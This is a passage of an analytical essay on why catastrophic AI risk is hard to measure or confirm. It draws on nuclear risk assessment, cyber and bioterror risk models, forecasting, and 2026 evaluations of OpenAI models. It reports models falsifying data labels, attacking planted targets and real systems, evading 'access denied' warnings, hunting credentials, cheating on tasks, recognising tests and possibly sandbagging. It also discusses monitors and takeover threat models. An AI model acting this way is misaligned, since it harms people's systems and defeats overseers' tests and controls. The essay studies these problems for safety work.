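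Newer models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two measures of them will rise together. For example, skill at crosswords would probably correlate with the ability to break into computers. The analyst should therefore compare changes between similar models as well as overall levels.

Suppose all this succeeded, and scores predicted uplift well. The next step, from uplift to catastrophe, would still be missing, and correlations don't carry over from one step to the next as readily as one might think. If r₁ is the correlation between score and uplift, and r₂ the correlation between uplift and the risk of catastrophe, the correlation between score and catastrophe can lie anywhere in the range

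r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If both correlations are 0.7, the correlation between the first measure and the final outcome can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, so even two fairly strong correlations are compatible with no relationship between them. For AI, r₂ is also unknown, and studying r₁ won't determine it.

It also doesn't help much if several intermediate measures agree. Benchmarks, uplift trials and simulated attacks all respond to how capable a model is, so they would tend to agree even if the risk of catastrophe depended mainly on something else, such as whether any competent group wants to kill thousands of people. Similarly, cardiologists knew that lowering cholesterol reduced heart attacks before the Scandinavian study counted deaths and showed that it also lengthened lives.

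## Can a risk model or a forecast stand in for the outcome?

Analysts can try to estimate the probability of the step from uplift to catastrophe even if nobody can observe it. Risk analysts break a disaster into steps that each happen more often than the disaster itself, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities. Forecasters estimate the probability of the disaster directly. Nuclear engineers have used the first method for half a century, long enough to compare its results with real accidents.

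### How a fault tree works

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as the loss of all cooling to a reactor, and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. An event tree runs forwards, from a first fault to its possible outcomes. If two independent failures must both happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either is enough, the rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) · P(B)

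Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in ten years on average and that each of its two backup generators fails one time in 100. Suppose also that one time in five, the operators can't restore power before the core overheats. The yearly risk from this sequence is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.000002

or one in 500,000.

The result can be far too low if the list of failures is incomplete. If one power cut in 1,000 comes with a flood that disables both generators, the flood adds 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, and the total risk is eleven times as high. An analyst who left out floods would miss most of the risk even if every other number were right.

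### Nuclear estimates against nuclear accidents

The first full assessment of this kind was the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400. At the time, no American commercial plant of the usual light-water type had damaged its core. According to Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report, the study estimated about 0.005 accidents a year for a fleet of 100 reactors. That is one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor operating for one year. The later record looks like this:

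| Record | Reactor-years | Accidents expected at the WASH-1400 rate | Core damage accidents observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US light-water reactors | 3,840 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Power reactors worldwide | 15,400 | 0.8 | 6, or 4 if Fukushima counts once |

At the study's rate, the chance of at least one American accident in that time was about 18 percent, so Three Mile Island alone does not show that the estimate was too low. The worldwide record is much harder to reconcile with the estimate. Even if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one accident, the chance of four or more accidents worldwide was below 1 percent.

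That comparison is partly unfair, because WASH-1400 concerned American plants and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Siu and colleagues object to pooling the world's reactors for this reason, and because plants have changed since the early accidents. But Fukushima is harder to dismiss, because a tsunami disabled its generators and WASH-1400 had given no figures for earthquakes and other external events, or for fires and floods inside a plant. Analysts later had to add risks that the earlier trees had left out. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 prompted engineers to develop detailed fire models. Years later, a French study found that the risk while a reactor is shut down or at low power could be comparable to the risk at full power.

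Estimates for the individual parts of the trees have been more accurate. The failure rates that analysts used for pumps, valves and similar components generally agree with operating records, as do the estimates for four of the five types of safety system that the NRC compared. There was too little data to judge the fifth. But early assessments relied on expert judgement to estimate how often accident sequences begin, and those estimates were too high.

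The total is still poorly tested. Siu and colleagues use the American record alone to calculate a 90 percent interval for the rate of core damage, from about one in 100,000 to one in 1,250 reactor-years. The interval includes WASH-1400's figure, but also figures many times higher or lower.

Experts argued about this from the beginning. In its review, the Lewis Committee said the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. In 1981, two years after Three Mile Island and five years before Chernobyl, the paper *WASH-1400* compared the prediction with experience and concluded that the estimated probability of a core melt could not be too low.

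### A risk model for cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the same approach to AI. The team, led by the research organisation SaferAI, built nine models, each for one kind of attacker and target. One covers criminals who break into small businesses, lock or steal their data and demand a ransom. The yearly harm is

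expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the probabilities of its steps. Murray and colleagues took these steps from MITRE's catalogue and assumed that every one must work. Each step's probability is the chance that it works given that the previous one did.

The inputs differ greatly in quality:

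| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| What the AI can do | Measured on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench |
| Attackers, attempts, success and damage without AI | Estimated from crime data, security companies' reports and past cases, then reviewed by one expert |
| How a benchmark result changes each of those figures | Judged by nine experts for the ransomware model, and by simulated experts for the other eight |

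The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each of ten factors and five levels of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers.

These judgements determine how much risk the model attributes to AI, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data link them to benchmark scores. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends relying on experts by noting that the NRC does too. The precedent is reasonable, but nuclear engineers could later replace many of the guesses with counts of actual events.

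The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of their estimate without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. The combined distribution was so lopsided that the average loss lay above the middle half of the estimates, so a small share of very high estimates accounts for much of the expected loss.

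The simulated experts were five versions of a language model, each told to answer as a different specialist. On the ransomware model, their probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

Another odd result is that current AI reduces the expected loss in two of the nine models. This is partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges, which cut off the long upper tail and lowered the average even where they saw little real change.

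Multiplication can also turn modest errors into large ones. If ten factors are each uncertain by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. If the experts share a bias that puts all ten factors off by a factor of two in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 1,024.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as finding which step of an attack AI helps with most. Similarly, the NRC often looks at the difference between a plant's calculated risk before and after a change, because many of the errors affect both figures and cancel out.

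The model's output also doesn't distinguish a catastrophe from many smaller losses. It is an expected loss in dollars, so a thousand attacks that each cost a million dollars count the same as one that costs a billion, though only the billion-dollar attack would reach California's threshold. Murray and colleagues recognise that decision-makers may want the probability of exceeding a given loss, but experts find extreme losses hard to estimate. The models also assume that attackers can get past any safeguards, and they leave out new defences that potential victims might adopt.

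Still, ransomware is common, so researchers could check part of this model. They could record its predictions for attacks on small businesses in advance, then compare them with counts from insurers and the police. That would resemble the NRC's checks on pumps and valves.

### A risk model for biological attacks

There is less to check in biology. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, models an epidemic started by a lone attacker. In its scenario, AI increases by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also makes a significant difference in a study of attack planning. The yearly probability of such an epidemic might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, which would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies roughly two million deaths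 per epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median ranges, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

An uplift trial can test the first of these assumptions. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the groups differed by about −1 percentage point on the core tasks, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −9 to +6, so a ten-point rise looks unlikely for mid-2025 models on those tasks. But no trial can show how many people would try to start an epidemic, or how far it would spread.

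Developers have mostly left such calculations out of their safety policies. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five companies' policies dated between December 2023 and March 2025 and found no process in any of them for estimating the probability of catastrophe. They argue that a company should publish a number even if it is a guess, and that the number should include risks the company has not thought of. There is a good case for publishing one, since outsiders can then dispute a particular assumption. But a company cannot estimate unknown risks by multiplying the probabilities of individual steps, because it does not know what the steps are.

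### Forecasting an epidemic

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028.

The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent. The researchers then asked the experts to suppose that language models had gained several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median rose to 1.5 percent. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell back to about 0.4 percent.

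Most of the experts in the forecasting study expected models to match a top team of virologists on the test only after 2030. But *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8 percent. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. Matching a top team is harder than beating the average expert, but further testing for the forecasting study put o3 at about the team's level too, so most of the experts' forecasts were too late by about five years or more.

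The Forecasting Research Institute also scored forecasts of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Respondents had expected about five times as many novices with AI to complete the core tasks as did. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the result, most respondents slightly lowered their forecasts of an outbreak in 2028, and their answers moved closer together. They had also seen each other's forecasts, so the narrower range may be due as much to discussion as to the trial result.

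Forecasters therefore underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in a laboratory. These corrections are useful, but they don't show whether the epidemic forecast is too high or too low.

The epidemic forecast is much harder to score. A 2028 without such an epidemic would be only 1.01 times as likely under a risk of 0.3 percent as under 1.5 percent, so it would take about 190 such years to favour the lower figure by a factor of ten. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher figure by a factor of five, but only if investigators could agree on how it began, and they still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

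Researchers could instead check whether events that a forecaster gives a 0.3 percent chance happen about 0.3 percent of the time. But they would need about 1,000 resolved questions with that forecast to expect even three events. Most of those questions would have to be about something other than engineered epidemics, and skill at forecasting other subjects may not carry over to epidemics.

The forecast that AI multiplies the risk by five compares 2028 with a 2028 in which AI lacks those abilities. Nobody can observe that increase, because 2028 will happen only once, with whatever models exist by then.

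### When the calculation itself is wrong

The range around an estimate usually covers uncertainty about its inputs. It leaves out the possibility that the whole argument is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the calculated risk is very small. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

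A risk report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that a developer calculates a yearly risk of one in a million, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model behind the calculation is wrong, and that the risk is 1 percent if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million, of which ten come from the possible flaw. If the developer refined the calculation until it gave one in a billion, the total would fall only from 11 to 10 in a million. The chance of a flaw matters far more:

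| Chance that the model is wrong | Total risk, if the calculated risk is one in a million |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 in a million |

One in 1,000 is probably an optimistic estimate of how many papers are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though the calculations are simple and lives depend on them.

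The flaw can be in the underlying theory, in the model built from it or in the arithmetic. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, physicists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. WASH-1400 had the same kind of flaw because it left out earthquakes and floods.

A safety analysis for a particle collider on Long Island put the risk that it would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the analysis had used the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for survival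 bias. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk fell further, so a flaw in the argument doesn't necessarily mean that the machine is dangerous.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated risk is tiny, an unknown error is more likely to mean the true risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. This does not extend to larger risks. If there is a one in ten chance that the experts' 1.5 percent rests on a bad argument, and the risk would be 1 percent in that case, the total is 1.45 percent. The formula is therefore a serious challenge to a developer's claim of a one in a million risk, but makes little difference to the epidemic forecast.

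The formula also needs a value for the risk if the argument is wrong, and Ord and colleagues admit that there is very little basis for choosing one for the collider. The 1 percent in the first example is a judgement, and it is harder to defend than the calculation it corrects. If it is replaced with 0.01 percent, the total falls to 1.1 in a million and the correction almost disappears.

A developer can add a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. A later analysis of whether another collider could make dangerous black holes did this. It argued first that the black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, those made in a collider could be dangerous while those made in nature were harmless only if black holes shed their electric charge quickly, and current physics suggests that they could not. Even if they could, the long survival of certain dense stars ruled out rapid destruction of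 the Earth. A developer could show that its model lacks a dangerous ability and, separately, that its safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability. But if both claims depend on tests that the model can recognise, that flaw could invalidate both.

### From common outputs to rare ones

Forecasts of rare model outputs are easier to check, because researchers can produce enough outputs to test them. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the riskiest prompts in a small test and extend it. Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of rare floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and in one of them the tail becomes nearly straight on a suitable scale.

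Suppose that the riskiest one in 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful reply, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. In the method's terms, −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the forecasts are:

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest prompt | Chance of a harmful reply |
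|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 1 in 49 |

When Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of the single riskiest prompt, 72 percent came within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk about twice as often. Because ten prompts determine the line in the first method, a slightly different test set can change its forecast considerably.

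*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) asks a related question. Let F be the share of prompts whose risk is no higher than some limit. The probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the limit is

1 − Fⁿ

If one prompt in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, the probability that at least one of 10,000 new prompts exceeds it is 63 percent. The researchers used 309 requests in 25 wordings each, and predicted the risk in 70 percent of these prompts from the other 30 percent. Their forecast covered little more than twice as many prompts as the test contained, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast for more than a hundred times as many in some cases. It may also be easier than forecasting real use if different wordings of the same request appeared in both the 30 percent and the 70 percent.

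Even perfect forecasts of this kind would leave most of the question open. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a billion. At a billion queries a day, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 percent on the first day and 99.9 percent within a week. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is therefore about what happens after someone receives it. That person may be a student who ignores the answer, or a member of a group that has a laboratory and wants to act on the answer.

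Researchers can draw another 90,000 replies from the same model under the same conditions and grade them within days, but they can't repeat real attacks that way. To extrapolate to large events in the world, they would need a long record of smaller ones produced in the same way. Ransomware provides such a record, and a line fitted to it might predict the largest ordinary losses fairly well. But that line would be little help in predicting an attack that used a new method to shut down a power grid, and there is no record of epidemics started with a chatbot's help.

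## What stays unconfirmable, and how are decisions taken without it?

A developer that wants to release a model has to judge how risky it is. A trial can show whether the model helps novices grow human cells, but not whether that help will lead somebody to start an epidemic. If no epidemic comes, nobody will be able to tell whether the developer's safeguards prevented one.

### Three kinds of claim

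| What would settle the claim | Example about misuse | Example about the model's own behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A test that somebody could run now | This model helps novices assemble DNA | This model attacks a planted target in fewer than 1% of simulated runs |
| Only the harm itself | Uplift of this size leads to an attack | A model that behaves well in simulations will attack when the target is real |
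| Nothing, even afterwards | This safeguard prevented an epidemic last year | Withholding that model prevented a catastrophe |

Some claims in the top row are still open because nobody has run the test. For example, a few million dollars and a year of work would probably settle the effect of 2026 models on novices in a laboratory. More funding wouldn't settle whether a given uplift leads to an attack. An attack carried out with the model's help would support that claim, but a year without one would be very weak evidence against it.

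Claims about prevention are even harder to confirm, because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. Medicine has this problem with individual patients. In the Scandinavian study, 74 fewer people died on simvastatin than in a placebo group of almost the same size, yet nobody can name one person whom the drug saved. Doctors can accept this because they know the drug's average effect over thousands of patients, but there is no such average for a safeguard against catastrophe.

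Investigators can replay records to test safeguards only after a real incident. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This is useful evidence, but live agents might have looked for another route if blocked.

Release decisions tend to mix these kinds of claim. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Part of its evidence was a test in which Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with the same test could check the refusal rate, but only severe harm could refute the claim that this rate, together with the other safeguards, is enough to keep severe harm rare.

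### Why one catastrophe outweighs many quiet years

About 255 years without a catastrophe would be needed to favour a yearly risk of 0.1 percent over one of 1 percent by a factor of ten, whereas a single catastrophe would favour the 1 percent figure by the same factor.

The imbalance is much smaller when the suspected risk is high. If the yearly risk is either 10 or 50 percent, three years without a catastrophe favor 10 percent more strongly than one catastrophe favors 50 percent. A clean record is therefore evidence against a risk as high as 50 percent, but it provides little evidence about the lower risks that most of the argument is about.

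Tests have the same imbalance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an experiment in which Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task where the model could falsify data labels. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the rule of three, the true rate under those conditions is probably below one in 6,700 runs. That is a low bound, but it applies only to this behaviour in this simulated task.

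OpenAI accepts this point about its own tests. Astra never attacked the targets OpenAI had planted near a set of very hard hacking tasks, but the company writes that this does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in the real world. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to explain this limitation further.

People can sometimes show that something is safe by explaining how it works. Engineers don't need to watch a new bridge for a century to know that it will carry a lorry, because they understand steel and can calculate the load. Such an explanation can establish safety when a track record can't, which is roughly why the FDA requires a known mechanism when it approves a drug from animal studies. Nobody can explain a large language model's behaviour that well.

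### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability if the testers haven't found the right way to bring it out.

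On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of one common class of software flaw. Another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent with several. The first result had therefore measured the testers' methods as much as the model.

For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think the problem can be solved in principle, because testers only need to elicit more of a model's abilities than attackers will. Testers have advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and the freedom to train the model further. Those advantages disappear if somebody steals or publishes the weights, and they may not be enough against a government's best people. If a model acts on its own, testers have no human attacker to outperform. They would have to find even the abilities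 that the model could use and they could not, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way for testers to know when they had found them all.

The 2026 models have added a more awkward difficulty. METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated, and the result depended on what it did with those attempts:

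| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Evaluators therefore do sometimes judge what a model can't do, using more than one score. But such a judgement depends on their general experience of the model, and an outsider has no calculation to check.

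### Can a safety margin cover the gap?

The standard reply is that engineers never know the exact strength of anything, so they allow a margin for error. Barnett and Thiergart trace this idea to the first safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which called for a "safety buffer". Under this approach, the developer decides what level of ability would be dangerous and acts well before a model reaches it.

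Let T be the dangerous score on some test, and g the largest factor by which better methods might later raise a model's measured score. The developer should act once the measured score reaches

T / g

Suppose that a model able to exploit half the flaws would be dangerous. With a safety margin of five, the developer would act at 10 percent, so GPT-4 Turbo, at 5 percent, would have passed as safe. But better methods raised its score twentyfold. A margin of 20 would have lowered the threshold to 2.5 percent and flagged GPT-4 Turbo, but it would also flag almost any model with measurable skill.

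Barnett and Thiergart object, more fundamentally, that nobody knows how large the gap is between the warning signs and the dangerous ability. It may be so small that a model crosses it between two rounds of testing. If one underlying improvement produces both the signs and the ability, they may arrive together, and no safety margin would help.

The reply seems stronger than Barnett and Thiergart allow where misuse is concerned. Developers can retest old models whenever methods improve and record how much the scores rise. After a few dozen such comparisons, they would have a reasonable estimate of g, and the jump that Project Naptime achieved might turn out to be an extreme case. Barnett and Thiergart note that many benchmarks show steady improvement with the same model and no sudden jump. But a margin calculated from unintentional failures doesn't protect against a model that deliberately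 does badly, because its true ability could be any distance above its score.

A developer can also give up on the upper bound, assume that the model has the dangerous ability, and rely on safeguards and the model's good behaviour. The developers have increasingly done this. The decision then depends entirely on tests of how the model behaves, which have their own weakness.

### When a model recognises the test

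Some patients take their pills only in the days before a clinic visit. Their blood tests look good, so the doctor overestimates how well they are protected for the rest of the year. A model that detects a test may likewise behave differently than it would elsewhere, and the tests are then not a fair sample of its behaviour.

How much this matters depends on how often the model notices. Let a be the share of test runs in which it recognises the test, and suppose that it always behaves well when it does. If the testers observe misbehaviour at a rate r, the rate in runs that the model takes to be real is

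r / (1 − a)

In the baseline version of Apollo's labelling task, which did not explain the harm, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6 percent of samples when it reasoned at maximum length. If the same share applied to the labelling task, Astra's corrected rate would be 0.34 percent, which is still very low.

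That correction is reassuring only if the model always mentions what it has noticed. If it recognised 99 percent of the runs but usually did not mention it, the corrected rate would be 17 percent. Nobody knows the true value of a. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

In a different check, OpenAI had Astra and Sol each continue 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company, with simulated tool responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a reduction of 53 percent. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of the tasks and Sol in 2.8 percent, so Astra may have looked better only because it noticed the test more often. OpenAI therefore excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested. Astra's advantage should have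 shrunk if that explanation were right, but it grew to 57 percent.

This is good evidence that openly expressed awareness does not explain the improvement, but it does not rule out unexpressed awareness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarizes the launch evidence, also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. The check is therefore weakest for models that leave such information out, which are the ones that would most need checking.

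Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets in AISI's simulations only when it knew the targets were fake, those results exaggerate the danger. But in the earlier live incidents, some models attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI released Astra.

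*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model scored slightly lower on some biology tests, while one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model deliberately underperformed. This is unproven, since differences between the tests or chance could produce the same pattern, but the possibility means that a lower score no longer gives much assurance of lower ability.

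### One attempt or many?

If tests can't settle the matter, experience might. Developers release a model, watch it fail in small ways and correct it before the stakes rise. People who agree on most of the facts above disagree mainly about whether this will work for the most dangerous systems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that it will not. Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Thiergart wrote their papers. Yudkowsky and Soares say people can study and correct an AI system only while it is too weak to stop them. They expect developers will eventually build one that could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. Developers will have tested their methods only on weaker systems, in conditions that can't fully match those the powerful system will face, so the methods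 must work the first time. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't bring back for repairs.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea of a single decisive moment. They argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, most slowly where mistakes are serious, because organisations take time to change, and that a capable model has only as much power as people give it. They expect that most failures will appear first where the stakes are modest, giving companies, courts and regulators time to respond. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb and correct many kinds of harm, and they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative.

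*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for very long tasks and gave to a limited number of its staff. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited use. It took this experience as support for releasing systems in stages.

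The post is dated 20 July, nine days after OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. Both sides can cite the break-in. People noticed the failure, investigated it and tried to correct it, and nobody died, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect things to go. But OpenAI had seen warning signs in May and misread them, so it missed a chance to learn from a smaller failure.

The next model's behaviour is better evidence, because it shows whether a correction carried over. On OpenAI's planted targets, Sol mounted substantial attacks in 55.4 percent of runs at maximum effort and Astra in none. OpenAI says it had not built training exercises to match this test, and had only penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they arose. If so, the effect of the training generalised to a situation it had not covered. In another test built after training, Astra still tried to get round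 warnings such as "access denied" in 19 percent of runs, down from 64 percent for Sol. In the coding simulation, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of these numbers, because the numbers come from models that people could still switch off, and their claim is about a model that people can't. By the logic of their argument, good behaviour in weaker systems offers almost no reassurance. An understanding of how models acquire their aims ought to reassure them if it repeatedly led to correct predictions about the behaviour of much more capable models before anyone built them. Strong reasons to believe that no system could gain decisive power ought to reassure them too.

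Different evidence should change Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A severe harm with no milder version before it would count heavily against that view. So would evidence that companies were handing consequential decisions to AI systems much faster than anyone could check the results, or that corrections made to one generation of systems regularly failed in the next. Higher benchmark scores would not be enough, because Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what people let it do.

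Both sides could watch that last test, and developers could run it by carrying a correction forward unchanged and counting how often it fails. Failures would strengthen the case that there is only one attempt, while successes would strengthen the case for gradual correction, but only for the range of ability covered. The dispute about the decisive system would remain, because only the harm itself could settle it.

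### Acting because nobody can rule it out

Developers can't wait for that dispute to end. Their usual rule has been to add safeguards once they can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, without first proving that the model has it.

A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let q be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, L the loss that a precaution would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worthwhile if

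q > C / L

If a filter costs $100 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion, it is worth having whenever q is above 1 percent. A halt that costs $5 billion and prevents the same loss needs a q above 50 percent. "We can't rule it out" is therefore a better argument for a cheap safeguard than for an expensive halt, unless the possible loss is enormous. People who count human extinction as a possible loss will favour a halt even at a small q. The weak point in this calculation is the size of the loss, L, because it depends on what attackers or the model would do, which nobody can test.

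Anthropic applied a rule of this kind to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It put the model under the stricter protections that its policy reserved for systems able to give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that level of capability for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 had reached it, but could no longer rule it out, partly because of the uplift in its planning trials. Keeping the old safeguards would have required showing that the model was harmless. Anthropic also had to show that the new safeguards were good enough for release, and it judged the evidence itself.

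OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In February 2026, the company released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, a classification it made as a precaution. In June, it again wrote that it was "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models as High, in both cybersecurity and biology. That wording lets OpenAI apply the safeguards without claiming to have shown that the models have the ability. The evidence is rising scores and the lack of any convincing sign that the models fall short of High, and the burden of proof again lies on whoever would call them harmless.

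### The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

Astra started out under the same rule. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's use as an agent, including in training.

By 1 September, OpenAI had demonstrations of what Astra could do, which were much stronger evidence than doubt. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took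 full control of a well-protected operating system. These results are lower bounds on Astra's abilities, in Barnett and Thiergart's sense. A Critical rating requires only a lower bound, so the demonstrations were enough for the decision and nobody had to prove what Astra could not do.

The decision to release Astra two days later was different because it required OpenAI to believe that its safeguards would hold. For that, OpenAI relied on the refusal rate, the planted targets, the coding simulation and layers of monitoring. Outside groups tested the model and reported their doubts. Apollo, for example, doubted the value of its own low figures. OpenAI bore the burden of proof under its own policy, and it also decided when it had met that burden. The process took 27 days from the first announcement.

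Training decisions followed a similar pattern. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, until it had "more evidence of alignment". At the same time, it extended its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. One can weigh that cost against the risk in the calculation above.

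OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, saying that its new safety and security requirements were in place. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that OpenAI must be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when its confidence in safety is insufficient. By that standard, the company has to justify continuing. But OpenAI did not publish how much confidence would be sufficient, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

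### Withholding one model and releasing the next

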